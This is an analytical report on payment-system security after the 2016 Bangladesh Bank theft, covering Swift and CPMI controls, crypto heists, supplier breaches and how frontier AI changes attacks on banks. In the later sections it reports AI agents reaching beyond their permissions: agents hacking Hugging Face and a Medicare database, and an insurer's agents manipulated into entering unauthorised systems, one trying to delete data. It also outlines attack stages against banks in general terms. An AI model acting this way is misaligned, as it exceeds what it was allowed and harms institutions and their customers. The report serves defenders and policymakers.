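The fifth element most directly addresses what went wrong in 2016, when staff in Dhaka emailed a New York address that nobody read at weekends. Sharing a phone number is easy, but a bank that holds a payment at another bank's request may be liable if the payment turns out to be genuine. The CPMI therefore suggests that operators and participants consider indemnity agreements, which settle in advance who bears that cost. Without one, a cautious legal department could use up the few hours in which a recall might still work.

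The CSP already covers much of the second and third elements for Swift's users, so the CPMI's strategy adds most for domestic payment systems, many of which had no comparable rules. In Switzerland, for example, the National Bank issued its own endpoint rules in 2022 for banks that use the Swiss Interbank Clearing system, and the first independently checked attestations followed in 2024 (Meier, de Jocas and Caviezel, *Your guide to SWIFT and SIC EPS attestations 2025*).

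It is unclear how far other countries have gone. The governors of the major central banks committed to the strategy, and the CPMI warned that the flexibility it allowed "should not lead to inaction or slow progress". The CPMI promised to monitor progress through 2018 and 2019 and then decide whether to do more. Its 2019 survey assessed 20 intended outcomes, such as whether an operator has procedures for answering a request to stop a payment. Its presentation of the survey that November listed these outcomes but gave no results. In October, the CPMI had published a toolkit with a template that central banks can use to measure their own systems, but there was no penalty for ignoring it.

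### Catching a false order

The thieves in Dhaka delayed discovery by more than a day by stopping a printer and deleting records. Finextra's *Swift introduces Daily Validation reports to help combat fraudulent messages* (2017) describes a tool that counters this tactic. Swift compiles a list of the bank's messages from Swift's own records and delivers it by a separate route, so intruders who alter the bank's records do not alter the list. However, the report arrives after the orders have gone, and somebody has to read it. With such a report, the duty officer in Dhaka might have seen the theft on Friday morning, when most of the money was still in the false accounts in Manila, instead of Saturday afternoon.

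Swift's Payment Controls service works earlier, checking outgoing messages against the bank's rules and usual pattern. It can hold a suspect message before it is delivered. The checks run at Swift, so an intruder who controls only the bank's own machines cannot tamper with them.

The best sign of fraud is probably the route, meaning the pair of banks a payment moves between. In a Swift study reported by FF News, the vast majority of the fraudulent payments investigated over 15 months went between banks that had not dealt with each other in the previous 24 months. Thieves can learn a bank's working hours, its usual amounts and the wording of its orders, but they still have to send the money to an account they control, at a bank the victim has rarely paid before. A rule that held every first payment on a new route would catch most such thefts.

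Checking unusual payments takes more work at some banks than at others. Bangladesh Bank's staff sent so few orders that they could have checked every unusual payee by phone. A large commercial bank opens new payment routes every day, and staff who release hundreds of genuine payments for every fraudulent one may stop looking carefully. AI could help by ranking the alerts better. After a pilot in early 2024, Swift added an AI model to Payment Controls. The model looks for suspicious activity using records of billions of transactions, with identifying details replaced by codes. Swift says the service has gained more than 1,000 customers since December 2024, but most of its 11,500 institutions still do not use it.

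Swift has also tested a fraud-detection model that several banks train together through federated learning. Each bank trains the model on its own data and shares what the model has learned, without handing over customers' records. Swift (2025) reported that in trials with 13 banks, the shared model was twice as effective at detecting fraud in real time as models trained on one bank's data alone. The trials used ten million artificial transactions, so they did not test how real thieves would adapt to the detector, and the gain in live use could be smaller. The headline result also doesn't show how many genuine payments the model would stop, which determines whether a busy bank can use it.

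### Fewer thefts through Swift

Large, publicly known thefts through Swift have been much rarer since February 2019, the date of the last bank theft in the US indictment. According to the National Bank of Belgium's 2024 report, Swift told its overseers that no customer had reported an incident involving a fraudulent message since the start of 2021. The overseers attributed this to the programme, citing its "successful track record".

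Better defence is a plausible cause. The endpoints that thieves attacked in 2015 and 2016 were badly protected, and the mandatory controls address the specific weaknesses they exploited. FF News also reported that banks were detecting more of the attempts, as one would expect if thieves were still trying and the controls were working.

But the figure includes only reported incidents, and banks have a history of not reporting thefts. Thieves took about $12 million from Banco del Austro in Ecuador in January 2015, and Swift said it first learned of this from a Reuters inquiry in 2016. The public heard about Bangladesh Bank's loss from a Manila newspaper. Swift has since pressed its customers to report thefts to it, but a bank that has attested to full compliance has one more reason to stay silent. Small losses are the easiest to hide, and Swift noticed in 2019 that thieves had moved to smaller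 orders, typically between $250,000 and $2 million each.

Under-reporting probably cannot explain the whole decline. A theft of $100 million involves a correspondent bank, a receiving bank and usually the police in two or three countries, so it is hard to keep secret. There may well have been more small thefts than the record shows, but many unreported large ones are much less likely.

### Cryptocurrency

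North Korean hackers have kept stealing. On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether, a cryptocurrency, from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, and five days later the FBI said North Korea was responsible. The theft was worth nearly four times as much as everything the six banks in the indictment sent out between 2015 and 2019.

Bybit kept the ether in a wallet that ran on software from a supplier called Safe and required several people to approve each transfer. The thieves took over a Safe developer's computer and altered the web page on which Bybit's staff approved transactions. The staff saw a routine transfer to another of Bybit's own wallets, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet.

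The method closely resembles the Swift thefts. The signatures were genuine, as the messages from Dhaka were, and the system did what authorised people had apparently told it to do. The differences all helped the thieves. No correspondent bank could query the order, and the thieves did not need to bribe a branch manager or rely on a holiday in Manila. The transfer was final within minutes, and within two weeks they had turned most of the ether into bitcoin.

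It is unclear whether Swift's reforms pushed the North Korean hackers towards cryptocurrency. *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025) reports that criminals in British retail fraud respond to tighter controls at one institution by switching to smaller banks and payment firms with weaker ones. But those fraudsters can change targets easily, and the North Korean hackers appear to have been stealing from banks and cryptocurrency companies at the same time. The same indictment alleges that the bank thieves took $75 million from a Slovenian cryptocurrency company in December 2017, a month before the theft from Bancomext in Mexico. As exchanges came to hold billions of dollars, cryptocurrency would have attracted them even if banks had done nothing.

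Counts of failed attempts would help settle the question. If the hackers were still attacking banks and failing, the defences would deserve the credit. If they had stopped trying, they could return when cryptocurrency exchanges become harder to rob, and banks' controls would then face a test they have not had for years. Swift reported a general fall in customer incidents, which fits either explanation. The most likely explanation is that the programme made banks harder to rob at about the time a more profitable target appeared.

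### Suppliers

A run of thefts in Brazil in 2025 closely resembled the Swift heists, but took place in a domestic payment system. Many smaller institutions connect to Pix, the central bank's round-the-clock instant payment system, through suppliers such as C&M Software. In the early hours of 30 June 2025, thieves used C&M's connection to send payment orders in its clients' names, taking money from the clients' reserve accounts at the central bank. One client, BMP, lost 541 million reais (about $100 million), roughly what the New York Fed paid out of Bangladesh Bank's account in 2016.

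An employee of C&M told police that he had sold the thieves his login for 5,000 reais and then taken another 10,000 to run commands for them, less than $3,000 in all. With his help, they did not need to spend a year inside the network. At the end of August the same thieves or others sent orders worth about 710 million reais through a second supplier, Sinqia. Most of that money came from an HSBC account, which shows that a small supplier's weak security can expose a large bank. In September the central bank capped transfers at 15,000 reais for institutions that connect through such suppliers. The cap limits what thieves can take in one order, but it also restricts honest customers.

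These thefts are poor evidence that Swift's reforms pushed attackers to other targets, since the suspects were Brazilian criminals with no known link to the Swift heists. They show that the weak point can be a company that is neither the bank nor the network. The CSP has begun to deal with this. Its control on outsourced critical activities became mandatory in the 2024 version. According to usd, the 2026 version treats any endpoint that reaches Swift through a service provider's shared systems as part of the customer's connection. As a result, some banks that used to fall in the lightest category now have to meet more controls.

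A well-run supplier can be safer than a small bank's own two-person IT department, but outsourcing concentrates risk. An intruder in a supplier may be able to send payment orders for dozens of banks on the same night, rather than for just one. The attestations that clients file separately are a weak check on this because they all rely on the same supplier's assurances.

### Other networks

Swift's controls apply only to its users' Swift connections. China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which started in 2015, carries messages and also clears and settles payments in yuan. Russia's central bank built its messaging network, SPFS, after Western politicians suggested in 2014 that Russian banks be cut off from Swift. A bank that uses Swift and one of these networks can truthfully attest that it meets every Swift control even if its other connection is poorly protected. Some of the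 same staff and computers may serve both connections.

The CPMI's strategy was meant for this situation, since it applies to any wholesale payment system or messaging network and calls for operators to coordinate with one another. The central banks of China and Russia were both members of the committee when it adopted the strategy. But the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, suspended the Russian central bank from its meetings in March 2022, and in 2024 the EU barred its banks outside Russia from connecting to SPFS. Neither decision was about payment fraud, but as a result, if thieves sent false orders through SPFS, the banks and central banks behind Swift would have no ordinary working channel for hearing about it.

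## What does frontier AI add to an attack on payments?

In April 2026 the US AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker break into software), including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to the Financial Times' *IMF warns new AI models risk ‘systemic’ shock to finance*, Anthropic first gave the model to about 40 organisations, most of them American, so that they could repair the flaws. In May officials at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) wrote, in a post that Security World Market reprinted, that even non-experts could use the model to find and exploit such flaws. Stronger models have appeared since.

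Banks use these operating systems and browsers in their offices. A flaw in one of them could let an attacker into the office network, which is as far as the Dhaka thieves had got in March 2015, ten months before they reached the Swift system. The thieves then had to send believable orders, hide them and collect the money. In the IMF note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) expect AI to make attacks faster, more frequent and broader, and worry less about new kinds of attack. If they are right, a thief with AI would go through the same stages but save far more time at some than at others.

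### Getting in and looking around

The thieves got into Bangladesh Bank with a dozen emails from a supposed job applicant. AI can now write such emails in any language, tailor each one to its reader, and make up the applicant. CrowdStrike (2026), a US security company, reported in May that North Korean hackers were using AI to deceive staff at financial firms on a large scale. According to SecurityBrief Asia's coverage of the same research, a group that CrowdStrike calls Famous Chollima doubled its operations with AI-generated identities, and another, Stardust Chollima, tripled its pace with fake recruiters and staged video meetings. Their targets included consumer banks and cryptocurrency exchanges.

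CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and those two figures measure how active the groups were, not how many firms they broke into. It also counted 43% more intrusions at financial institutions over two years, but included only those in which a person typed the commands. The count is therefore weak evidence about AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

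Agents matter more when attackers get in through software flaws. The Korea Daily's *AI hacking* (2026) quotes Kim Bum-soo, a professor at Yonsei University in Seoul, who says AI can find large numbers of flaws that attackers used to ignore because they were rarely useful. An attacker who combines several of these flaws may get in even when no single one would be enough.

Reducing the skilled work needed for a break-in also changes which banks are worth robbing. Spending a year on Bangladesh Bank was worthwhile because the bank kept about $1 billion in New York. If AI agents did most of the work, a bank with $2 million abroad might be worth robbing too, and small banks are the most likely to have weak endpoints.

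The Dhaka thieves spent longer finding the payment system than on anything else inside the bank, so AI would probably save the most time there. The best evidence of what AI agents can do comes from break-ins that no criminal ordered, because hacking real organisations is stronger evidence than a score on a test network. Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that the US developer OpenAI disclosed in July that its own agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Australian officials later said that OpenAI agents had also hacked a Medicare database.

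Attackers may not need AI agents to find a way in quickly. The Korea Daily describes a Microsoft report of October 2026 on a China-linked group that attacked IT service suppliers. The group used access that clients had already granted to the suppliers' apps, and in some of the attacks it took control of a client's cloud systems in under three hours. The newspaper does not say whether AI helped the group, but the attacks are worrying either way for banks that connect to Swift through a supplier.

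Frontier AI models are less familiar with payment software than with cloud services or web browsers. The IMF officials wrote in May that financial software is harder to target than open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. They expected this protection to erode quickly as developers train models on more material, AI capabilities spread and code leaks. Obscurity therefore protects a bank's payment system only temporarily. Separating payment machines from the office network, as Swift's controls require, offers better protection, because an agent that searches a thousand times faster still needs a path to those machines.

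### Orders, concealment and cash-out

A language model would probably have caught the missing routing information and misspelled payee in the Dhaka orders by comparing each draft with the message standard and the bank's earlier orders. Banks should not rely on such errors to stop another theft. No published investigation has yet described thieves using AI to write payment orders, so this use of the models is a guess, though a fairly safe one.

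A better-written payment order still has to go to an account the thieves control, usually on a route the victim has rarely used. An AI agent could search the victim's records for a foreign bank the victim pays every week, and the thieves could then look for an account there. That would defeat a check on new routes, but the thieves would have few banks to choose from and would still need to get an account at one of them.

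Agents could also send many more of the small payment orders that thieves already favoured by 2019, because each extra order would add little work for them.

To hide each theft, the hackers tailored their software to the way the bank kept its records. AI makes this tailoring much easier, because current models write code quickly and can adapt a program to an unfamiliar system. The models cannot alter Swift's daily list of a bank's messages, so a bank that reads the list every morning would find a theft about as quickly as before.

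Fast attacks can also be noisy. In South Korea, regulators detected more than 4.4 million attempts to scan financial firms' systems from 3 am on 21 October 2026 and warned the firms the same day. They did not say whether AI was behind the scans. *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims* (Jun, 2026) reports that noise can also serve as cover. Daishin Securities, a brokerage, noticed suspicious access to one server on 17 October and had to go through more than 60,000 signals disguised as legitimate requests to confirm a leak. It announced the result 11 days later, which is longer than the Dhaka thieves needed.

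Of the stages of an attack, AI changes the cash-out least. On 29 October 2026 thieves took $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the largest exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea two days later. The theft took 20 minutes, according to the Korea Daily. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, expected the thieves to spend months moving the money in pieces through smaller exchanges (Condon 2026, *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack*).

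Money stolen from a bank is harder to turn into cash than cryptocurrency, because it arrives first at another bank. The thieves in Manila relied on false accounts, a cooperative branch and casinos. AI might help with the accounts, since the tools that fake a video meeting with a recruiter could presumably also get an invented customer past a bank's video identity check. But a new account that suddenly receives $20 million still raises questions, as it did in RCBC's settlements department, and somebody has to collect the cash.

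The thieves opened their Manila accounts almost nine months before they used them. If AI agents had cut the break-in to a week, arranging the accounts would have become the slowest part of the plan. An attacker who only wants to stop payments would not need accounts.

### South Korea, autumn 2026

On 30 September 2026 a South Korean financial firm detected the first of a series of data leaks. Smalley calls the series the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Shinhan Bank reported the next day that the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers had leaked. KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank then reported leaks affecting far fewer customers.

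The number of affected firms grew for five weeks. By 6 October, at least seven had lost data on some 68,000 people. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) gives the regulators' figures for 14 October, and Jun counted 20 firms two weeks later. By 3 November, 37 firms had reported 40 incidents, with about 473,000 records leaked, according to *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건⋯금융권 580곳 보안 전수점검* (도, 2026), a Korean-language report for the news site iNews24. The victims included four banks, five savings banks, ten electronic payment firms and three cryptocurrency businesses.

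Part of the growth came from better counting. KB Kookmin first reported 119 affected customers, then raised the figure to 2,210 people, including 460 employees, after a review with the supervisor. Even the final total is small by Korean standards, since a 2025 breach at the retailer Coupang affected 33 million people.

Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-language program that autonomously runs penetration tests, which are attacks that firms order on their own systems to find weak points. ARTEX can scan systems for flaws and work out possible routes of attack, which used to take a human expert (Lee 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*). CrowdStrike found that the attacker had combined it with three AI models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running agents (Lee 2026, *Korea intensifies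 efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). According to Coker (2026), *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, the tools also included Anthropic's model Claude. Investigators have not settled who the attacker was, or whether there was only one.

None of the three models CrowdStrike named was among the strongest available in October. If its findings are right, attackers did not need the best AI to get into some of South Korea's largest banks, and holding back the most capable models would not have stopped them. The developer of ARTEX has since stopped releasing new versions because of the misuse, but anyone who downloaded the program still has it.

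### What the attackers took

The attackers mostly took personal data, but reports differ on which data. The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026) reported on 5 November that the leaks did not include names, national identification numbers or bank account numbers. 도 reported on the same day, from the same regulator's announcement, that they included all three, and that only account passwords and similar data seemed safe. The second report is more plausible, because Daishin had already said that its leak included customers' names and encrypted account numbers, and in mid-October the regulators had listed identification numbers among the leaked data.

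The firms also reported losing a total of about 1 billion won ($745,000), less than 1% of the amount stolen through Manila in 2016. According to 도, the money came from small cryptocurrency exchanges, electronic payment firms and online lending platforms. The thieves emptied hot wallets (cryptocurrency wallets connected to the internet) and took spendable points and deposits that the lending platforms held for their customers in pooled accounts. Individual customers had not lost money by then.

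Somebody therefore moved money out of financial firms' accounts without permission. But nobody has reported a false payment order from one bank to another, or any contact with Swift or a correspondent bank. ETNews' *Cyberattacks Spread From Banks to Securities, Insurance and Crypto Firms* (2026) describes attacks that reached internet-facing servers and staff systems but not the banks' more tightly secured core networks.

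Customers' reaction may seem out of proportion to the thefts. Demand deposits at the five largest banks, which customers can withdraw at any time, fell by 3%, or about $15 billion, from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October, according to *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026). The fall was some 20,000 times what the thieves had taken by November.

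It is hard to say how much of the fall the attacks caused, because 30 September is the end of a quarter, when companies often move large sums. The figure also combines all five banks, so it would not have changed if money had moved from the three breached banks to the other two, Woori and NH NongHyup, which had detected attempted attacks but found no leak. Fixed-term deposits also fell, by 2.7 trillion won after five months of growth, which is consistent with some customers being worried.

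In November, hackers breached the Financial Security Institute, the state-run body that assesses the security of Korean financial firms. The Korea Times' *Financial Security Institute reports data leak following hacking attack* (2026) reported that the breach affected the website the institute uses for its assessments, and that information firms had submitted about their own security might have leaked. Nobody has publicly linked this breach to the earlier ones. If the files did leak, an attacker could use them to find weaknesses at many firms, and an AI agent could work through those weaknesses quickly.

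### Missing patches

A more ordinary explanation for the Korean breaches is that the firms had neglected basic security. *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites* (Pape, 2026) describes attackers who got in through peripheral systems that ordinary good practice would have secured. Korean regulators had inspected 555 financial firms by 8 October and found shortcomings at 130. Some had not installed the latest security updates or were running systems that the manufacturer no longer supported. Others had nobody watching their systems at night, or weak checks on who could log in from outside. AhnLab, a Korean security company, traced intrusions over the previous month to weaknesses such as temporary files left in a sales support system and external backup services.

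The evidence that the attackers used AI was also thinner at first than the headlines implied. On 14 October the regulators were still investigating whether AI had been used at all, according to another Korean-language report, *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출⋯금융위, 보안체계 전면 재점검* (도, 2026). Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, argued that human hackers would have needed weeks or months for attacks on this scale. But criminals have used automatic scanners for decades, so breadth and speed alone are weak evidence of AI. CrowdStrike's list of models and the traces of ARTEX are better evidence.

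Both explanations are probably true. The missing updates and forgotten servers were there before September, mostly unexploited, but somebody could now look for them at dozens of firms in the same few weeks. Attackers used to overlook many small firms with poor security because there were too many to try, and AI makes that less likely.

The published figures do not show how many of the 37 victims were among the 130 firms with shortcomings. If most were, stricter enforcement of the existing rules would prevent much of the damage, but if most had passed the inspection, then the inspection covered the wrong things.

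Infrequent supervision is a problem in either case. Korean firms must have an outside vulnerability check at least once a year, and regulators plan to require two a year from large firms, plus extra checks on demand. Swift's users attest to their compliance with its security controls once a year. The attackers in the Korean case went from one victim to 37 in five weeks, so a firm could pass its check, fall behind on updates and be attacked long before the next one.

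The attackers apparently did not get from the outer systems to the banks' core networks, which is the most encouraging fact for payments. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, told the Korea Times that they had come in through a window rather than the front door and had got only some of the information. Korean rules on network separation, which keep firms' internal systems apart from the internet, may be part of the reason. Yet the authorities have set up a task force on lifting those rules entirely, because the rules also hinder AI-based defences. The task force will discuss replacement safeguards. If these are weaker, the next attackers may reach the core networks.

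### Many banks at once

In May, the IMF officials were more concerned about what they called correlated failures, in which many firms fail together for the same reason, than about a large theft. Banks around the world use the same operating systems, cloud services and specialised suppliers. Attackers who found a flaw in a shared product could exploit it against every bank that uses it, and AI shortens the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it widely.

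Suppose a bank has to pay out $100 million today and expects to receive $95 million, so it needs only $5 million of its own money. If attacks have knocked out the banks that owe it money, it needs the full $100 million by the evening. It can try to borrow, but lenders may keep their cash if they don't know which banks are in trouble. It can sell bonds, but if many banks sell the same bonds on the same afternoon, the price drops and every bank that holds them looks weaker. The IMF officials listed these effects, along with a loss of confidence among customers, as possible results of an attack on several institutions at once.

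Defensive measures can add to the disruption. Under the Korean regulators' inspection of about 580 firms, a firm that finds a serious flaw must immediately shut down the affected service and block outside access. It may restart an important service before repairing it only if it has other controls in place and the chief executive approves. In October, researchers found flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, that let an attacker run commands on a server remotely. Although the shutdown rule makes sense for one firm, it could take many firms offline on the same day if a similar flaw turned up in software that most of the 580 relied on for payments.

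Several things can limit such a crisis. Central banks can lend to sound banks that run short of money. Large banks do not all run the same payment software, and they have more staff and money to repair it than the small firms that lost funds in Korea. A large bank can also normally cover a 3% fall in demand deposits. Only the beginning of the chain occurred in Korea, since payments between banks kept working, so the attacks there do not show what would have happened if the core systems of even two or three large banks had stopped.

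Poorer countries would have fewer resources to help them recover from an attack. The IMF officials warned that attackers might concentrate on emerging and developing countries because their defences are weaker. A modern version of the 2016 attack on Bangladesh Bank could hit several of these countries' central banks in one weekend.

Banks' most widely shared technology is the cryptography behind their signatures. Public-key methods, which are common for digital signatures, depend on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time, and AI models have begun to find unexpected ways to attack problems of this kind. Anyone who worked out a bank's secret key from public information could sign payment orders in the bank's name without entering its network, so its endpoint controls would not help. In January the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2026) published a non-binding roadmap for moving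 to methods that should resist quantum computers, which would break the most widely used public-key methods. It suggests 2030 to 2032 for the most critical systems and 2035 for the rest. Those dates are based on estimates of when a powerful enough quantum computer will exist, so they could be too late if someone finds a mathematical shortcut sooner. In November Anthropic published a new quantum attack, found by one of its models, on a family of problems related to the replacement methods. A panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack does not break the new US standards and advised everyone to keep moving to them. The Record reported in December that US officials had urged a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, though they saw no immediate and widespread threat. For payments, the ability to replace a signing method quickly may matter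 more than the choice of method, because old signatures on settled payments are of little use to a thief and a bank that changes its keys in time loses little.

### No proven AI-run theft through Swift

Nobody has yet publicly proved that AI carried out a theft through a payment messaging network. The Korean attackers used AI agents but are not known to have sent a payment order between banks. The Binance theft was far larger, but the target was a cryptocurrency exchange, and the published evidence does not show that AI played a part. The Korea Daily discussed the theft under the heading of AI hacking but gave no evidence that AI was used. Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, reports that Binance was investigating an engineer's compromised laptop, which sounds much like the method used against Bybit in 2025.

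Several things could explain the absence. Payment machines are better protected than the systems the Korean attackers reached, and a thief who gets to one still has to arrange the cash-out. Thieves can also steal more from cryptocurrency exchanges with less effort, at least for now.

Such a theft may also have happened without anyone recognising it. Investigators in Korea learned about the AI tools because the attackers left traces of them. A false order itself would not show whether a person or an agent wrote it.

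## What can financial authorities do about the AI models themselves?

The Federal Reserve can order a New York bank to repair its security, and the new Belgian law gives the National Bank of Belgium similar powers over Swift once it has designated the company. Neither authority can tell an AI company when to release a model or who may use it. Payment rules do not cover AI companies either. If thieves used a model to rob a bank in Dhaka, the bank would bear the loss.

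Some governments have rules for AI models, but officials outside the financial authorities enforce them. The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, including some developers outside the EU. The European Commission enforces those duties, but developers do not need a licence to release a model. In the United States, the Commerce Department can restrict technology exports, as it did with Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026. Central banks and financial supervisors can give orders only to the firms they supervise and have to persuade everyone else.

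### From April to October 2026

Days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of banks to discuss the cyber risk, according to Tronco's *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat* (2026). The meeting imposed no legal duties, but it probably had some effect because Powell led one of the banks' main supervisors and Bessent's department contains another.

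The FSB began in May, when its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, asked Anthropic to brief the board on what the model had been finding (The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* (2026)). The FSB has no authority over Anthropic, so it depended on the company's cooperation. After a meeting on 1 June, the board added that repairing flaws was important but that rushing the repairs could make things worse (MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026)). Banks normally test a security update before they install it, because a faulty one can stop payments too.

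On 10 June the FSB published a draft of 12 practices for financial firms that use AI, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Four are about how a firm governs AI as a whole, and eight are about how it chooses, tests and supervises particular uses. The final version appeared on 15 October, with more on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The practices are voluntary, and the FSB calls them a "menu". The law firm Linklaters expects that supervisors may still use them to judge whether banks meet binding duties, such as the rules on cyber resilience.

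The practices cover the AI that a bank uses, and only marginally the AI that a thief uses against it. The FSB did not write them to deal with the risks of frontier models, although some would help, as Orrick (2026), another law firm, pointed out. Under the most useful one for payments, firms would include AI attacks in their tests and exercises, share information and use AI tools in their own defence. DIGIT also describes a case study from the final report, in which a large life insurance company found in testing that its AI agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. A bank that let such an agent work with its payment software would give intruders another way to send an order that looks genuine.

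The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) brings together the EU's central banks, supervisors and the European Commission to watch for risks to the whole financial system. In June it raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" (ESRB, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026). It then adopted a formal *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), dated 25 June and published on 7 July.

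The ESRB is mainly concerned that there will be too little time to repair software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw often gives the software maker 90 days to repair it before publishing it. Experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, and the ESRB says frontier models can do it in minutes or hours. If too many critical flaws became known at once, banks would have to choose between staying exposed and installing repairs they had not properly tested.

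In the warning, the ESRB asks operators of important payment and settlement systems to review their defences, and the authorities that oversee them to make sure the systems are protected. It wants supervisors to make sure bank boards commit money and plan their responses. It also says the EU needs measures to get its member states access to new frontier models. The warning is not binding, and unlike an ESRB recommendation, it does not require authorities to either comply or explain why they have not. The National Bank of Belgium, as Swift's lead overseer, is therefore free to decide what the warning means for Swift.

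The European Central Bank (ECB) sent a public letter to the chief executives of the euro area's largest banks, which it supervises directly. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the ECB required each bank to assess the threat without delay and send its supervisors a plan by 31 October, with specific measures, funding, deadlines and people responsible. The supervisors then discuss the plan with the bank and check its progress, and the ECB compares all the plans and tells the banks what it has learned.

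Of all these steps, the ECB's letter comes closest to an order. It sets out expectations, but the ECB can follow up with binding requirements if a bank's controls are too weak. The letter does not cover Swift, AI developers or the smaller banks that answer mainly to national supervisors. European banks also had almost four months to write a plan, a slow timetable compared with the Korean attacks, which spread to dozens of firms in five weeks. The ECB also moved its yearly questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027, which gives banks more time for their plans but leaves supervisors with older answers for five extra months.

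### Bailey's letter to the G20

On 31 August the FSB published a letter from Bailey to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. He called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern for the financial system. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that Bailey wanted firms to prepare for several firms failing at once or for the failure of a shared supplier, and to be able to restore critical systems "from 'bare metal'", that is, on machines with nothing left on them. Martin compares this with a scenario in Britain's National Risk Register in which attackers overwrite the data of financial infrastructure and recovery could take years.

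Bailey also wrote that many countries have no system for managing the release and use of advanced models, and that governments should make supporting safe release "on a global basis" a priority (Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026)). PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* interprets the letter as a call for developers to test and secure a model before banks have to deal with it.

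The letter is not binding, and the finance ministers who received it do not usually regulate AI, but their governments can. The G20 includes both the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are. The FSB's membership is less suited to payments. It covers 24 countries and jurisdictions, and the FSB consults about 70 others through regional groups (FSB, 2026). Bangladesh, the Philippines and Belgium are all outside the 24.

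The FSB said in August that it was looking at what it could do within its mandate. Bailey wrote to the G20 again in October, and *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that the safe adoption of AI by financial firms will stay on the board's agenda next year. The board's members have authority over that subject, but deciding how developers release models remains a job for governments, and the G20 has no common rules for it.

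### Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had a model that could find them. When the maker of an operating system repairs a flaw, every bank that installs the update benefits, even if it has never used the model.

Updates from large software makers do not cover programs that a bank wrote itself or had a small supplier write, such as the link between its back office and its Swift system. Only someone with access to those programs can check them properly. The bank has an advantage over an attacker because it can give a model the full code, while the attacker has to probe from outside, but it loses that advantage if it cannot use a good enough model.

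Access to Anthropic's Mythos was a large part of the European complaint. Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026) reported that only some US banks had access in April. Bundesbank president Joachim Nagel said on 21 April that all relevant institutions should have it, partly to keep competition fair (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)). Eight days later Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, urged EU authorities to ask Anthropic or the Trump administration for access. Startmag's *Why European banks fear Claude Mythos from Anthropic* reported that Japan had gained access while Europe was still excluded.

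OpenAI saw an opportunity, and George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs its work with governments, wrote to the European Commission and EU member states to offer support (Payment Expert, 2026). European authorities could therefore use the competition between US companies to bargain, but they still depended on those companies' goodwill. In mid-July British banks also lacked access to Mythos, and a government adviser told Reuters that this showed why Britain needed to build its own AI (Seers, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). Bailey had got the FSB a briefing on the model, but the banks his own institution supervises still could not use it.

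It is unclear whether Swift or any central bank received the model. Swift had good reason to want it, since a flaw in its core could affect all 11,500 institutions on its network. Central banks had a similar reason, because they run systems such as Fedwire and T2.

In August Payward, the parent company of the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, joined the programme to look for flaws in its systems with a newer model, Claude Mythos 5 (Bacudo (2026), in *Payward joins Anthropic's AI cyber defence project*). Cryptocurrency exchanges are a sensible addition, because North Korean hackers now steal far more from them than they ever took from banks.

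### The June order

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration, citing national security, told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two strongest models. The order, which a US official said came from the Commerce Department, covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans, to be sure of complying (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the ban applied to foreign governments and companies as well as individuals.

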